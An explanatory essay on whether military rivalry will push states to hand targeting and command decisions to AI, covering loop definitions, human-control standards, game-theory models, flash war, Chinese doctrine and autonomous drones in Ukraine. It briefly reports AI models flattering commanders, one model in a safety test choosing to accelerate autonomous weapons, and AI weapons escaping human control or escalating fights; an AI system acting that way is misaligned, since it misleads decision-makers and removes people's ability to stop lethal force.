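# Will military competition push states to hand command decisions to AI?

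## What would it mean to hand a command decision to AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, recommend targets, plan operations and guide weapons. This software takes over work that officers and soldiers used to do, some of which is deciding whom or what to attack. Governments, soldiers and campaigners have argued since the early 2010s about how much of this work people must keep. Some worry that rival states will hand over more than they think wise, because each fears that its opponent will do so first and act faster. Judging that worry requires being precise about what a state would hand over, because an army can have a person approve decisions and still lose control of the outcome.

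### The kill chain and four decisions

Militaries describe an attack as a kill chain: finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding to attack, striking, and assessing the result. They can use AI at every step. Image-recognition software can scan drone video for vehicles and people and classify what it finds. A decision-support system, which recommends targets, plans or actions for a person to approve or reject, can rank the possible targets. On-board software can steer the weapon. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path and detonate on impact after losing its radio link, as Noah Tan recounts in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). AI can also help assess the damage, but Annett and Giordano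 warn in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that if the data systems that informed a strike also report its effects, commanders infer the outcome instead of observing it, and an early error can feed the next round of decisions.

A state can hand four decisions to AI along this chain or above it. The narrowest is firing on a target that a person has already chosen, as when a pilot gives up the controls for a drone's final dive. The second, choosing the target, is a larger step. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. The third is how to plan and direct an operation. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for AI agents that would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and offer commanders courses of action. The fourth is whether to start or escalate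 a war.

These decisions overlap. When a country is already at war, a warship's automatic missile defence makes a firing decision, but in a tense standoff the same system, on the same setting, could fire the first shot. A planning system that sends a brigade into one valley also largely determines which targets the brigade's officers will see.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually classify them by the human's place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, each attack needs a person's approval. A human on the loop can stop attacks under way, and a human out of the loop neither approves nor stops them. The US Department of Defense defines its own three categories in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) shows how the two sets of terms correspond.

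| Loop term | US category | The person's part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or specific group of targets | A "fire and forget" missile |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Monitors the weapon and can halt it | Automatic missile defence of a crewed ship |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | Activates the weapon | Israel's Harpy drone, which hunts for radar signals |

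The Pentagon formally classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, because they too can "select and engage targets" after activation with no further input. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator selected its targets. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members, but a general class, such as every tank of one model, does not qualify. Just Security describes a case where this rule is hard to apply. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval lets the swarm hunt for them one by one.

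The US definitions also mix capability with intention. They class a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, but as semi-autonomous if its makers and users *intend* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can reportedly fly an entire mission unaided, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Such a drone could therefore move from one category to another through a change in procedure alone. In September 2026, states negotiating under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum in Geneva that works by consensus, took a stricter approach. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that their working description of these weapons depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

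US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people, including senior officers, believe it does. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen quotes a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements and a four-star general who both thought it did, but he finds no such rule in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons or in any other Pentagon policy. Annett and Giordano repeat the mistake in 2026. The directive allows autonomous weapons, though most need approval from senior officials first.

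Targeting software can fall outside all three categories. First, the directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". A missile's onboard computer that cues targets to its operator is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but a stand-alone program that sends a list of targets to a headquarters is arguably not a weapon. Second, the categories all describe what happens after someone activates a weapon. If software nominates a building, an officer clicks "approve" and an aircraft drops a guided bomb on it, then on paper an operator selected the target and the bomb is semi-autonomous at most. The definitions do not account for how much of the selecting the software did. Just Security concludes that it is also unclear where AI planning agents would fit, and recommends that the Pentagon settle the matter in the revision that the White House ordered in 2026.

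### A hypothetical case: sixty nominations an hour

Suppose a decision-support system sends an officer 60 target nominations an hour, and checking one properly takes ten minutes. The officer can check six an hour and, to keep up, approves the other 54 unread. A human is then in the loop for all 60 decisions but in control of only six. Spending one minute on each nomination would be worse, because the officer would check none of them properly. The figures are invented, but the problem is hard to avoid. Checking every nomination would require either ten officers or a limit of six nominations an hour, and either remedy gives up some of the speed or savings that made the software attractive.

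The 54 are a case of nominal control, in which a person formally approves an action but lacks the time, information or freedom to refuse it. Time, information and freedom each provide a test of whether control is nominal.

The arithmetic shows the time test most plainly, while the information test is less visible. The officer needs some way to discover errors in the software's summary and to learn what the software left out, which ten minutes of rereading that summary can't provide. Annett and Giordano describe how ranking and filtering turn a decision-maker into a supervisor, who still holds the authority to decide but sees only the options that the system has put forward. The third test, freedom to refuse, concerns the organisation more than the machine. If superiors expect 60 strikes an hour, and a refusal needs a written justification while an approval needs one click, control may be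 nominal even over the six that the officer did read.

Diplomats have tried to address this problem in law. A July 2024 draft text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) extended its description of autonomous weapons to include those needing "only nominal human input after activation". The British disarmament group Article 36 welcomed the wording as a guard against bad-faith loopholes (*Comments on 26 July rolling text*, 2024), but later drafts replaced it. Even if they had kept it, it would have covered only weapons, not the software that supplies them with information.

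### Two standards for the human role

Article 36 also coined the best-known standard for what the person must contribute, "meaningful human control". UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the phrase to the group's commentary on British policy. Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 (2016), derived it from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatever, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not in control. He proposed four elements:

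- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate;
- timely human judgment and action, with the possibility of stepping in later;
- accountability.

Article 36 applies meaningful human control to each individual attack. As a rule of thumb, Moyes suggests that in equally complex surroundings, a user has less control the larger the area a weapon covers and the longer it operates. A wide stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small patch of land. The standard is also less strict than the phrase "meaningful human control" suggests. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) spread control across design and training, the attack itself and accountability afterwards, and accept that for very fast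 systems another machine might have to intervene in time.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from Directive 3000.09. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the CCW, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right human role varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. Shipboard guns and missile defences such as Phalanx and Aegis hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be better there. The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who controls every part of a weapon might still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively approving whatever strikes it recommends. Taking control away can also serve the operator's intentions,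 as when a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

The 54 unread approvals, then, fail both standards. The standards differ on when a human must contribute. Under the American one, the Congressional Research Service explains, the contribution can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which can be made some time before any particular strike.

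States contest "meaningful human control" on several grounds. One is that the phrase is vague. UNIDIR noted that people used it without saying whether they meant control over weapons, over certain functions or over attacks, and that "meaningful" is subjective. Moyes replied that "appropriate" is just as vague until someone spells out its elements, which seems right but leaves both terms vague. A stronger objection, which UNIDIR credits to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, is that large numbers of existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed version of the test. The United States adds that technical change would soon make any fixed standard obsolete.

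States disagree about what references to human control oblige them to do. Turkey told the September 2026 talks that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant human control, according to the United Nations transcript. Days later, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to choose its forms, while Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control. The drafters had tried to reconcile these positions with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025). The text that states adopted in September requires "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had already said, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous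 Weapons Systems* (2026), that it cared less about the term than about an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control.

### The dispute over the law of armed conflict

Three rules of the law of armed conflict matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to verify targets, choose their means carefully and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

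Some argue that a well-tested weapon and a competent commander can satisfy all three. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman defend this position in a 2013 paper subtitled *Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can*. The United States argues that the weapon need not judge whether something is a military objective, because the commander can make that judgment in advance and set limits to match. A commander might confine an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery targets an area of land, or set it to attack only signals that civilian objects do not emit, such as those of a military radar.

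Moyes agrees that machines do not apply the law, and quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli's remark that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law", but he draws the opposite conclusion. The treaty rules on precaution are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and require them to assess a specific objective in the circumstances at the time. Moyes argues that a machine therefore may not move from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgment, however well it performs. Programming that judgment in beforehand would, in his view, abandon the case-by-case approach on which the rules rest.

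The disagreement is largely about how much a single human judgment can cover. Moyes concedes that one attack may include several strikes on several vehicles, if the commander knows the area they are in. He fears that autonomy will stretch the idea of "an attack" until one approval covers a whole operation, and he doubts that national weapons reviews can prevent this, since the stretching would loosen the tests that reviewers apply. The United States replies that a weapon that discriminates better than the alternatives spares civilians, and that refusing it may be the less ethical choice. That is a strong point about outcomes, but it leaves open where one attack ends and the next begins, which Moyes admits existing law does not define either.

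The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would restrict autonomous weapons by type of target. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks states to ban those that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters at serious risk. It would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because a bus that carried troops yesterday may be a civilian bus again by the time the weapon arrives.

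The camps also disagree about accountability. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights law clinic (IHRC), presents human control as a way to make sure that someone answers for unlawful acts. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) likewise want human control to serve accountability and to keep decisions over life and property with a moral agent. The chair of the CCW talks told Reuters, in a March 2026 report carried by ThePrint, that some states see a gap because the law binds states and individuals but not machines. The Pentagon answers that the directive places legal duties on everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon. That answer works when the commander could foresee what the weapon would do, but it works less well for the scattered tanks, where, as Just Security observes, it is unclear whether the commander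 who approved the original formation would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

Human judgment does not guarantee a better result. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea. But he would keep the decision to kill in close ground combat with a person. His case supports the argument from accountability better than the claim that people make fewer mistakes, because he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

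## Why might competition push states to delegate, and what could hold them back?

An army that values accountability as highly as Ramos does may still give up human approval if it expects to lose by keeping it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that military rivalry could push states to do this even if their leaders see the danger and would all prefer less automation.

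### The race argument

The argument is that AI can sort sensor data and propose a response faster than any human staff, so a force that uses it can respond sooner than one that does not. Rivals will want the same advantage, and combat speeds up as each adopts AI. Human approval then becomes the slow step. Commanders can no longer understand a situation before it changes, so they hand over more decisions to keep up. Leaders may recognize that this could end in catastrophe and continue anyway, because they see defeat as certain if they stop.

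Hendrycks and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which leaders see a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AI weapons and a 99% chance of losing the war without them, and choose the weapons. If losing control meant extinction and the weapons removed any danger of defeat, that choice would make sense only to someone who thinks extinction is less than about ten times as bad as losing the war (0.99 divided by 0.10). If the rival also has the weapons and the war becomes an even fight, the threshold drops to about five times. That would be a strange judgment, since extinction would destroy the leaders' own country too. But leaders may discount the 10% because it is a guess about an unfamiliar technology, while they can plainly see the enemy's army.

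Deciding faster is a bigger advantage in some kinds of fighting than in others. Defenders have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but a brigade cannot move faster than its fuel trucks, however quickly its commanders plan.

In 2023 Hendrycks and his co-authors called for cooperation between states. In 2025 he and new co-authors proposed a form of deterrence, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that sees a rival nearing a decisive lead in AI would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking data centres. They also advised states to keep dangerous AI from rogue groups and to use AI to strengthen their own armed forces. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that such deterrence could slow a race, but objects that it risks military escalation, especially if developers harden their projects against cyberattack and leave missiles as the only threat.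 The proposal does less to keep humans in command, because threatening to bomb a data centre does not reveal whether a human or an AI approves a rival's strikes, and the advice to compete militarily leaves the pressure to delegate in place.

### A two-state game

In a simple game that models the problem, two states each choose whether to keep human approval or to delegate. Higher payoffs are better, and state A's is listed first.

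| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to delegate command decisions to AI or keep human approval, and higher scores mean better outcomes. If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping approval. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping approval. A therefore does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both end with 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a safety test for AI models, includes a version in which a state must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons. In the printed example, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit, so a government that consulted a model might get either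 answer.

Suppose failures of a side's own AI systems reduce the value of delegating by *c*. Delegating then yields 4 − *c*, compared with 3 for keeping human approval, if the rival keeps approval, and 2 − *c*, compared with 1, if the rival delegates. Delegating is the best choice only while *c* is below 1. If *c* is above 1, both sides keep human approval even without a treaty.

Near that threshold, safer systems can leave both states worse off. When *c* is 1.2, both states keep approval and each gets 3. If engineers cut *c* to 0.8, both delegate and each gets 1.2.

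The race argument therefore depends on how large the failures are, whether leaders notice them, and whether their own side suffers. No air force can overlook software that shoots down a friendly jet. But if software misidentifies a house in enemy territory, the commander who relied on it may never learn of the mistake.

### Flash war

Some failures happen only when both sides have delegated. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears a "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another so quickly that fighting escalates before people can understand or stop it. He takes the idea from the stock market's flash crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms amplified an ordinary fluctuation and about a trillion dollars of share value vanished in minutes.

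Prices soon recovered, and regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading for a set period when prices move too fast. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, points out that a market regulator can force every trader to pause at once, but no higher authority can do this to rival states. Wars could also be harder to end, because forces would act faster than political leaders could decide to stop them. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that there is no good way to call a timeout in war, though he still counts circuit breakers among the remedies worth pursuing.

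The analogy is imperfect because trading algorithms all operate on the same exchanges and can trade again a millisecond later, whereas missiles take time to arrive and are limited in number. Cyberspace resembles financial markets more closely. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing a program, MonsterMind, to block cyberattacks automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some have suggested it might one day retaliate automatically too.

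Fear of a flash war can restrain one state while giving its rival a reason to delegate first. Suppose, leaving *c* aside, that two automated forces together do an extra 2 points of damage to each side. Mutual delegation is then worth 0 to each state, so a state whose rival has already delegated does better to keep human approval and get 1. But if the rival keeps human approval, a state gets 4 by delegating and only 3 by keeping it too. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to commit first and make sure the other knows.

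Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would exempt time-critical defences. Five seconds might let an operator catch a glaring mistake, but it is too short to check a target. The exemptions also cover many situations where a flash war could begin.

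### The illusion of control

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College doubt that people can remain in control of a machine-speed system at all. They compare the officers in such a system to the heroine of the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who must wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. She falls behind and hides the surplus in her hat and blouse, so her supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

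Hill and Gerras argue that officers with a backlog of decisions will improvise in similar ways. Some will bundle many small recommendations into one approval, and others will accept whatever the software proposes. They may also change its settings without permission, so that it shows them less information or handles more cases alone. These workarounds clear the backlog but leave humans in control only in name. Hill and Gerras conclude that militaries will probably end up using AI that makes lethal decisions without human intervention.

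Their account of overloaded officers is persuasive. But delegation is inevitable only if the enemy also sets the pace of decisions, and their main example doesn't show that. They quote an Israeli intelligence officer who said that Lavender, a system for selecting bombing targets in Gaza, left another 36,000 targets waiting. Israel's own software created that queue. No opponent was making decisions at machine speed, and Israel could have approved fewer targets. A defender facing an approaching drone swarm would have much less choice.

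Writing from inside the US defence establishment, Annett (2026) suggests a compromise in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*. Human authority would shift with the phase of a conflict, with people in the loop for decisions that commit a country or risk escalation, and on the loop when speed matters more. This makes sense if someone can tell in time that an exchange has become escalatory, but people would struggle to do that in a flash war.

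### Chinese writing on "intelligentized warfare"

American arguments for speed usually refer to China. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which every part of the force uses AI. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, has called the shift to this kind of warfare a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decision-making. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) helped bring the phrase into English-language debate.

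The phrase "intelligentized warfare" makes Chinese strategy sound more radical than it is. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, finds that it extends an older plan to paralyse an enemy by dominating its information networks. The ambition is still broad. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 to trace what the PLA wants from AI in command, intelligence and targeting. These requests show what the PLA hopes to buy, but much less about who would approve the software's recommendations.

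Chinese experts also have serious doubts about military AI. Many of those CSET studied worry that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate wars, kill civilians and attack friendly forces. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, a separate summary of more than 50 Chinese articles, reports fears of rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war. According to the South China Morning Post, the official newspaper PLA Daily has warned that AI models flatter their users and so might confirm a choice a commander has already made. Editors check the newspaper's articles against party positions, as the translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* explains, so its warnings may be partly for show. The experts' articles are better evidence of real doubt because they describe weaknesses in China's own programme.

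Chinese experts also tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes relying on outdated projections. CSET compares this to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief during the Cold War that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an error doesn't change a state's choice, because delegating is better for it whatever the rival does. The error matters if states prefer mutual restraint even to a lead of their own. For example, if the lone delegator's payoff is 2.5 instead of 4, each state will keep human approval if it expects the other to (3 against 2.5), but delegate if it expects the other to delegate (2 against 1). An exaggerated estimate could then lead both to delegate, even though both prefer mutual restraint.

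In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if those decisions are bad.

### The case for more autonomy

The case for removing human approval is clearest in missile defence. Warships have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, and drone swarms could leave defenders on land with as little time to respond as warships have. The objection is that automation that works at sea may not work in other settings. Older systems such as Aegis follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, and they mostly detect fast objects in open air. Machine-learning systems can fail without warning when conditions differ from their training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly over Russia or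 Germany.

The same group considers jamming the strongest operational argument for delegation. A drone that needs approval becomes useless when the enemy cuts its link, while an autonomous one can continue. But losing the link also blocks any order to stop, so nobody can correct the drone's mistakes. Jamming also doesn't always justify letting the drone choose its target. An operator can choose it before the link fails, as in Operation Spiderweb, although this works less well for a moving column than for parked aircraft.

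Autonomous weapons can also keep soldiers out of danger. That appeals to any government, and perhaps especially to Russia and China, whose working-age populations are shrinking, as the Army War College's War Room (2024) observes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue, however, that leaders who expect fewer of their soldiers to die will find it easier to start and continue wars. Remote-controlled weapons already have this effect, but the need for operators limits how many a state can use.

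The heads of the defence companies Palantir and Anduril make strategic and moral arguments for military AI. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that adversaries will not pause to debate the ethics of military AI, so democracies that hesitate will fall behind. This is the race argument with the opposite conclusion, and if Chinese companies persuade Beijing of it too, both countries end up with the payoff of 2. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, argues that a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank is not morally superior to an autonomous weapon. He is right about the mine, but an army that turns down an autonomous weapon may use a drone with a human operator rather than a mine.

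Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues for delegation on humanitarian grounds. He claims that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though not perfectly. Soldiers sometimes commit crimes because they are frightened, exhausted or angry. A machine has no life to protect, so it could hold fire until a threat was certain, even if waiting led to its destruction. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes existing systems that detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites and can pause an attack.

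But a pause of that kind does not require removing the human. A machine alone should be compared with a soldier whom a machine can warn, the help Ramos said he could have used. Hill and Gerras would answer that the soldier makes the pair perform worse when decisions come too fast. That may be true of missile defence, but it is a weak reason to remove people from a slow search through a town, where civilians are most at risk.

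### What holds states back

Much of the resistance comes from soldiers. Scharre told Rodriguez that American officers strongly believe in keeping humans in the loop, out of a healthy scepticism about machines that sometimes get things wrong. Commanders also want to control their forces because they cannot plan around unpredictable units. Cavalry officers were similarly unenthusiastic about tanks, and Scharre expects what works in battle to decide the matter, even if it contradicts officers' current views.

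If a system proves unreliable, that scepticism can lead a military to stop using it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile defence shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were in the loop both times but did not fully understand what the system was doing. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (Scharre, Center for a New American Security, 2026) recounts that after the second incident the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. In the game, this corresponds to *c* rising above 1.

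Armed forces do not always react this way. The Pentagon continued the V-22 Osprey programme even though the aircraft, which takes off like a helicopter, crashed four times during development and killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme's managers had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The reactions may have differed because the Osprey endangered the people aboard, while a Patriot that nobody trusted endangered every friendly pilot within range. Scharre acknowledged to TIME that his concern about AI accidents is a minority view among security officials, who tend to put staying ahead of competitors first.

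This constraint is weaker in cyberspace, where other countries may suffer the damage from a failure. Russia's NotPetya worm spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and did $10 billion of damage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that armed forces may give AI agents authority because the agents are fast or too numerous to supervise, rather than because they are reliable. It also warns that attackers may tolerate the resulting mistakes more readily than defenders.

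Political leaders have their own reasons to keep control, especially over nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that elected leaders trust their own judgment too much to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons, and would face public outrage if they tried. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. In China, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can authorize a nuclear launch. Nuclear planners also need AI less, since they mostly choose large, fixed targets in advance.

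The Soviet Union partly automated the decision to launch nuclear weapons. If its Dead Hand system detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a junior official. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, suggest that a state might now automate nuclear launch to make its threats believable. They asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that intervened. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated nuclear launch, and were more willing to back down. Similarly, a player in a game of chicken gains by visibly giving up the ability to swerve. But the experiment measured how the targets of a threat would react, and a leader would still have to trust the machine enough to build it.

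Rulers may also distrust their generals more than their software. Xi Jinping has removed five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. An August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks attributes both these purges and the army's turn to AI to his lack of confidence in human commanders. He might therefore use AI to direct operations from Beijing while keeping the gravest decisions for himself, which would take control away from field officers but leave a human at the top.

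Scharre also disputes that there is an AI arms race. Scholars generally reserve the term for abnormally fast growth in military spending, often above 10% a year, and AI research accounted for only about 0.7% of the American defence budget in 2020. In the 2025 interview he put AI's share at roughly 1%. He sees a competition to adopt AI, which the armed forces that learn to use it best will win. AI Frontiers disagrees and calls the race more intense than earlier ones, because leaders believe that a small lead could be decisive and permanent. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge a race by spending or by leaders' fears. Spending would be a poor guide to delegation in any case, because removing an approval step costs almost nothing once the software is in place.

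If Scharre is right about adoption, inertia is part of what holds states back. CNAS blames the Pentagon's delays on slow purchasing, rigid bureaucracy and military cultures that resist change, rather than on ethical scruples. Inertia does not ensure caution, as the F-35 fighter took about 25 years to reach operational use yet went into production before its first test flight. Officials are also trying hard to overcome this inertia, and Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that pressure to match rivals can reduce tolerance for careful evaluation. Scharre expects the wider shift towards machine-speed war to take decades, which would leave time for failures to come to light if armies test their systems and report what goes wrong.

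## What do wars, accidents and experiments show?

In Ukraine, jamming has done more than the enemy's speed to shift decisions from people to the weapon itself. A small attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back the same way. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise on the same frequencies. Armies put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the noise gets stronger as the drone approaches. The pilot's signal also weakens with distance, and hills and buildings can block it once the drone dives. The link therefore tends to fail in the last stretch of flight, when the pilot most needs it.

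### From jamming to autonomy

Both sides have responded by putting a small computer on the drone. At this stage, a human operator still chooses the target and marks it on the screen while the link works. The software then keeps the target in the camera's view and steers towards it, even if it moves. A computer the size of a credit card is powerful enough for this, according to *Russia's Autonomous Long-Range Weapons* (2026), a study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the news site AIN. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that one Chinese model costs about $100.

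Better computers, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, can detect and classify possible targets on their own. In theory an operator then confirms the choice, but Molfar and AIN argue that removing this step would need no new hardware or software. Russia might want to remove it, they explain, because autonomous drones could hunt moving vehicles far behind the front without the satellite network, like Starlink, or chain of radio relays that a human operator needs. The weapons are also so cheap that an army can make up for a 25% error rate by launching more of them. But this calculation leaves out the harm that errors do to residents when the weapons are used in a city.

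Jamming can favour autonomous weapons, as an attack on Kyiv shows. On 2 December 2026 Russian drones killed at least nine people and injured 49 in the city. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, explained that one jamming "dome" stops drones that navigate by GPS and another stops those under radio control, so the drones still getting through had autonomous guidance. He called the result shelling "practically 'at random'" (UNITED24 Media, *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, 2026). This is good evidence of competitive pressure, although the mechanism differs from the one in the race argument. Russia needed weapons that worked without GPS or radio control, rather than faster decisions than Ukraine's, and it seems to have accepted less control over what they hit.

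### How far autonomy has gone in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to the New York Times, Ukrainian officials and specialists examined the wreckage and concluded that AI chose the drone's final target (summarised in The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators recovered a Jetson Orin module with unencrypted object-recognition code that they could still read.

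The code is stronger evidence of what the drone could do than of what it did in its last seconds. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) notes that the drone hit a wall before it reached its target, so the deaths do not show that the software mistook a civilian for a soldier, but they do suggest a loss of control. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that the drone had no connection to its operator, so nobody could have called it off.

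In July 2026, before the newspaper published its account, the Washington think tank CSIS judged that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) uses this term for a drone that receives a goal and then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. CSIS thinks Russia's V2U has come closest. Yet the same paper calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and warns that Russia is already fielding such systems. The two statements are consistent only if "autonomous" has two meanings. A drone that people send to an area, where it selects and attacks a target, would fall short of CSIS's end-to-end standard but could still meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

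Ukraine appears to be behind Russia in this respect. Beskrestnov said in September that Russian software could recognise a soldier by his weapon and that Ukraine was not yet using such technology on a large scale, according to *"Russia Has Long Used Such Technology"* (Skubey, 2026), an article by the Russian state outlet RT. Lenta.ru's *Ukraine's Forces Entrusted Strikes on Russia to AI* (2026) reports a claim by Russian security sources that Ukrainian AI drones often fly deep into Russia without an operator's control. This claim does not establish that the drones choose their own targets.

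An earlier claim of a first autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces loyal to the government in Tripoli had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, to pursue General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in that fighting, or that one had killed anyone, so the case is at most evidence of technical ability.

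Command software has advanced with less publicity. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot, and it tracks whose drone is where. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Each strike by a small drone still occupies three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. An army short of soldiers therefore has a reason to automate even when nobody is jamming its drones.

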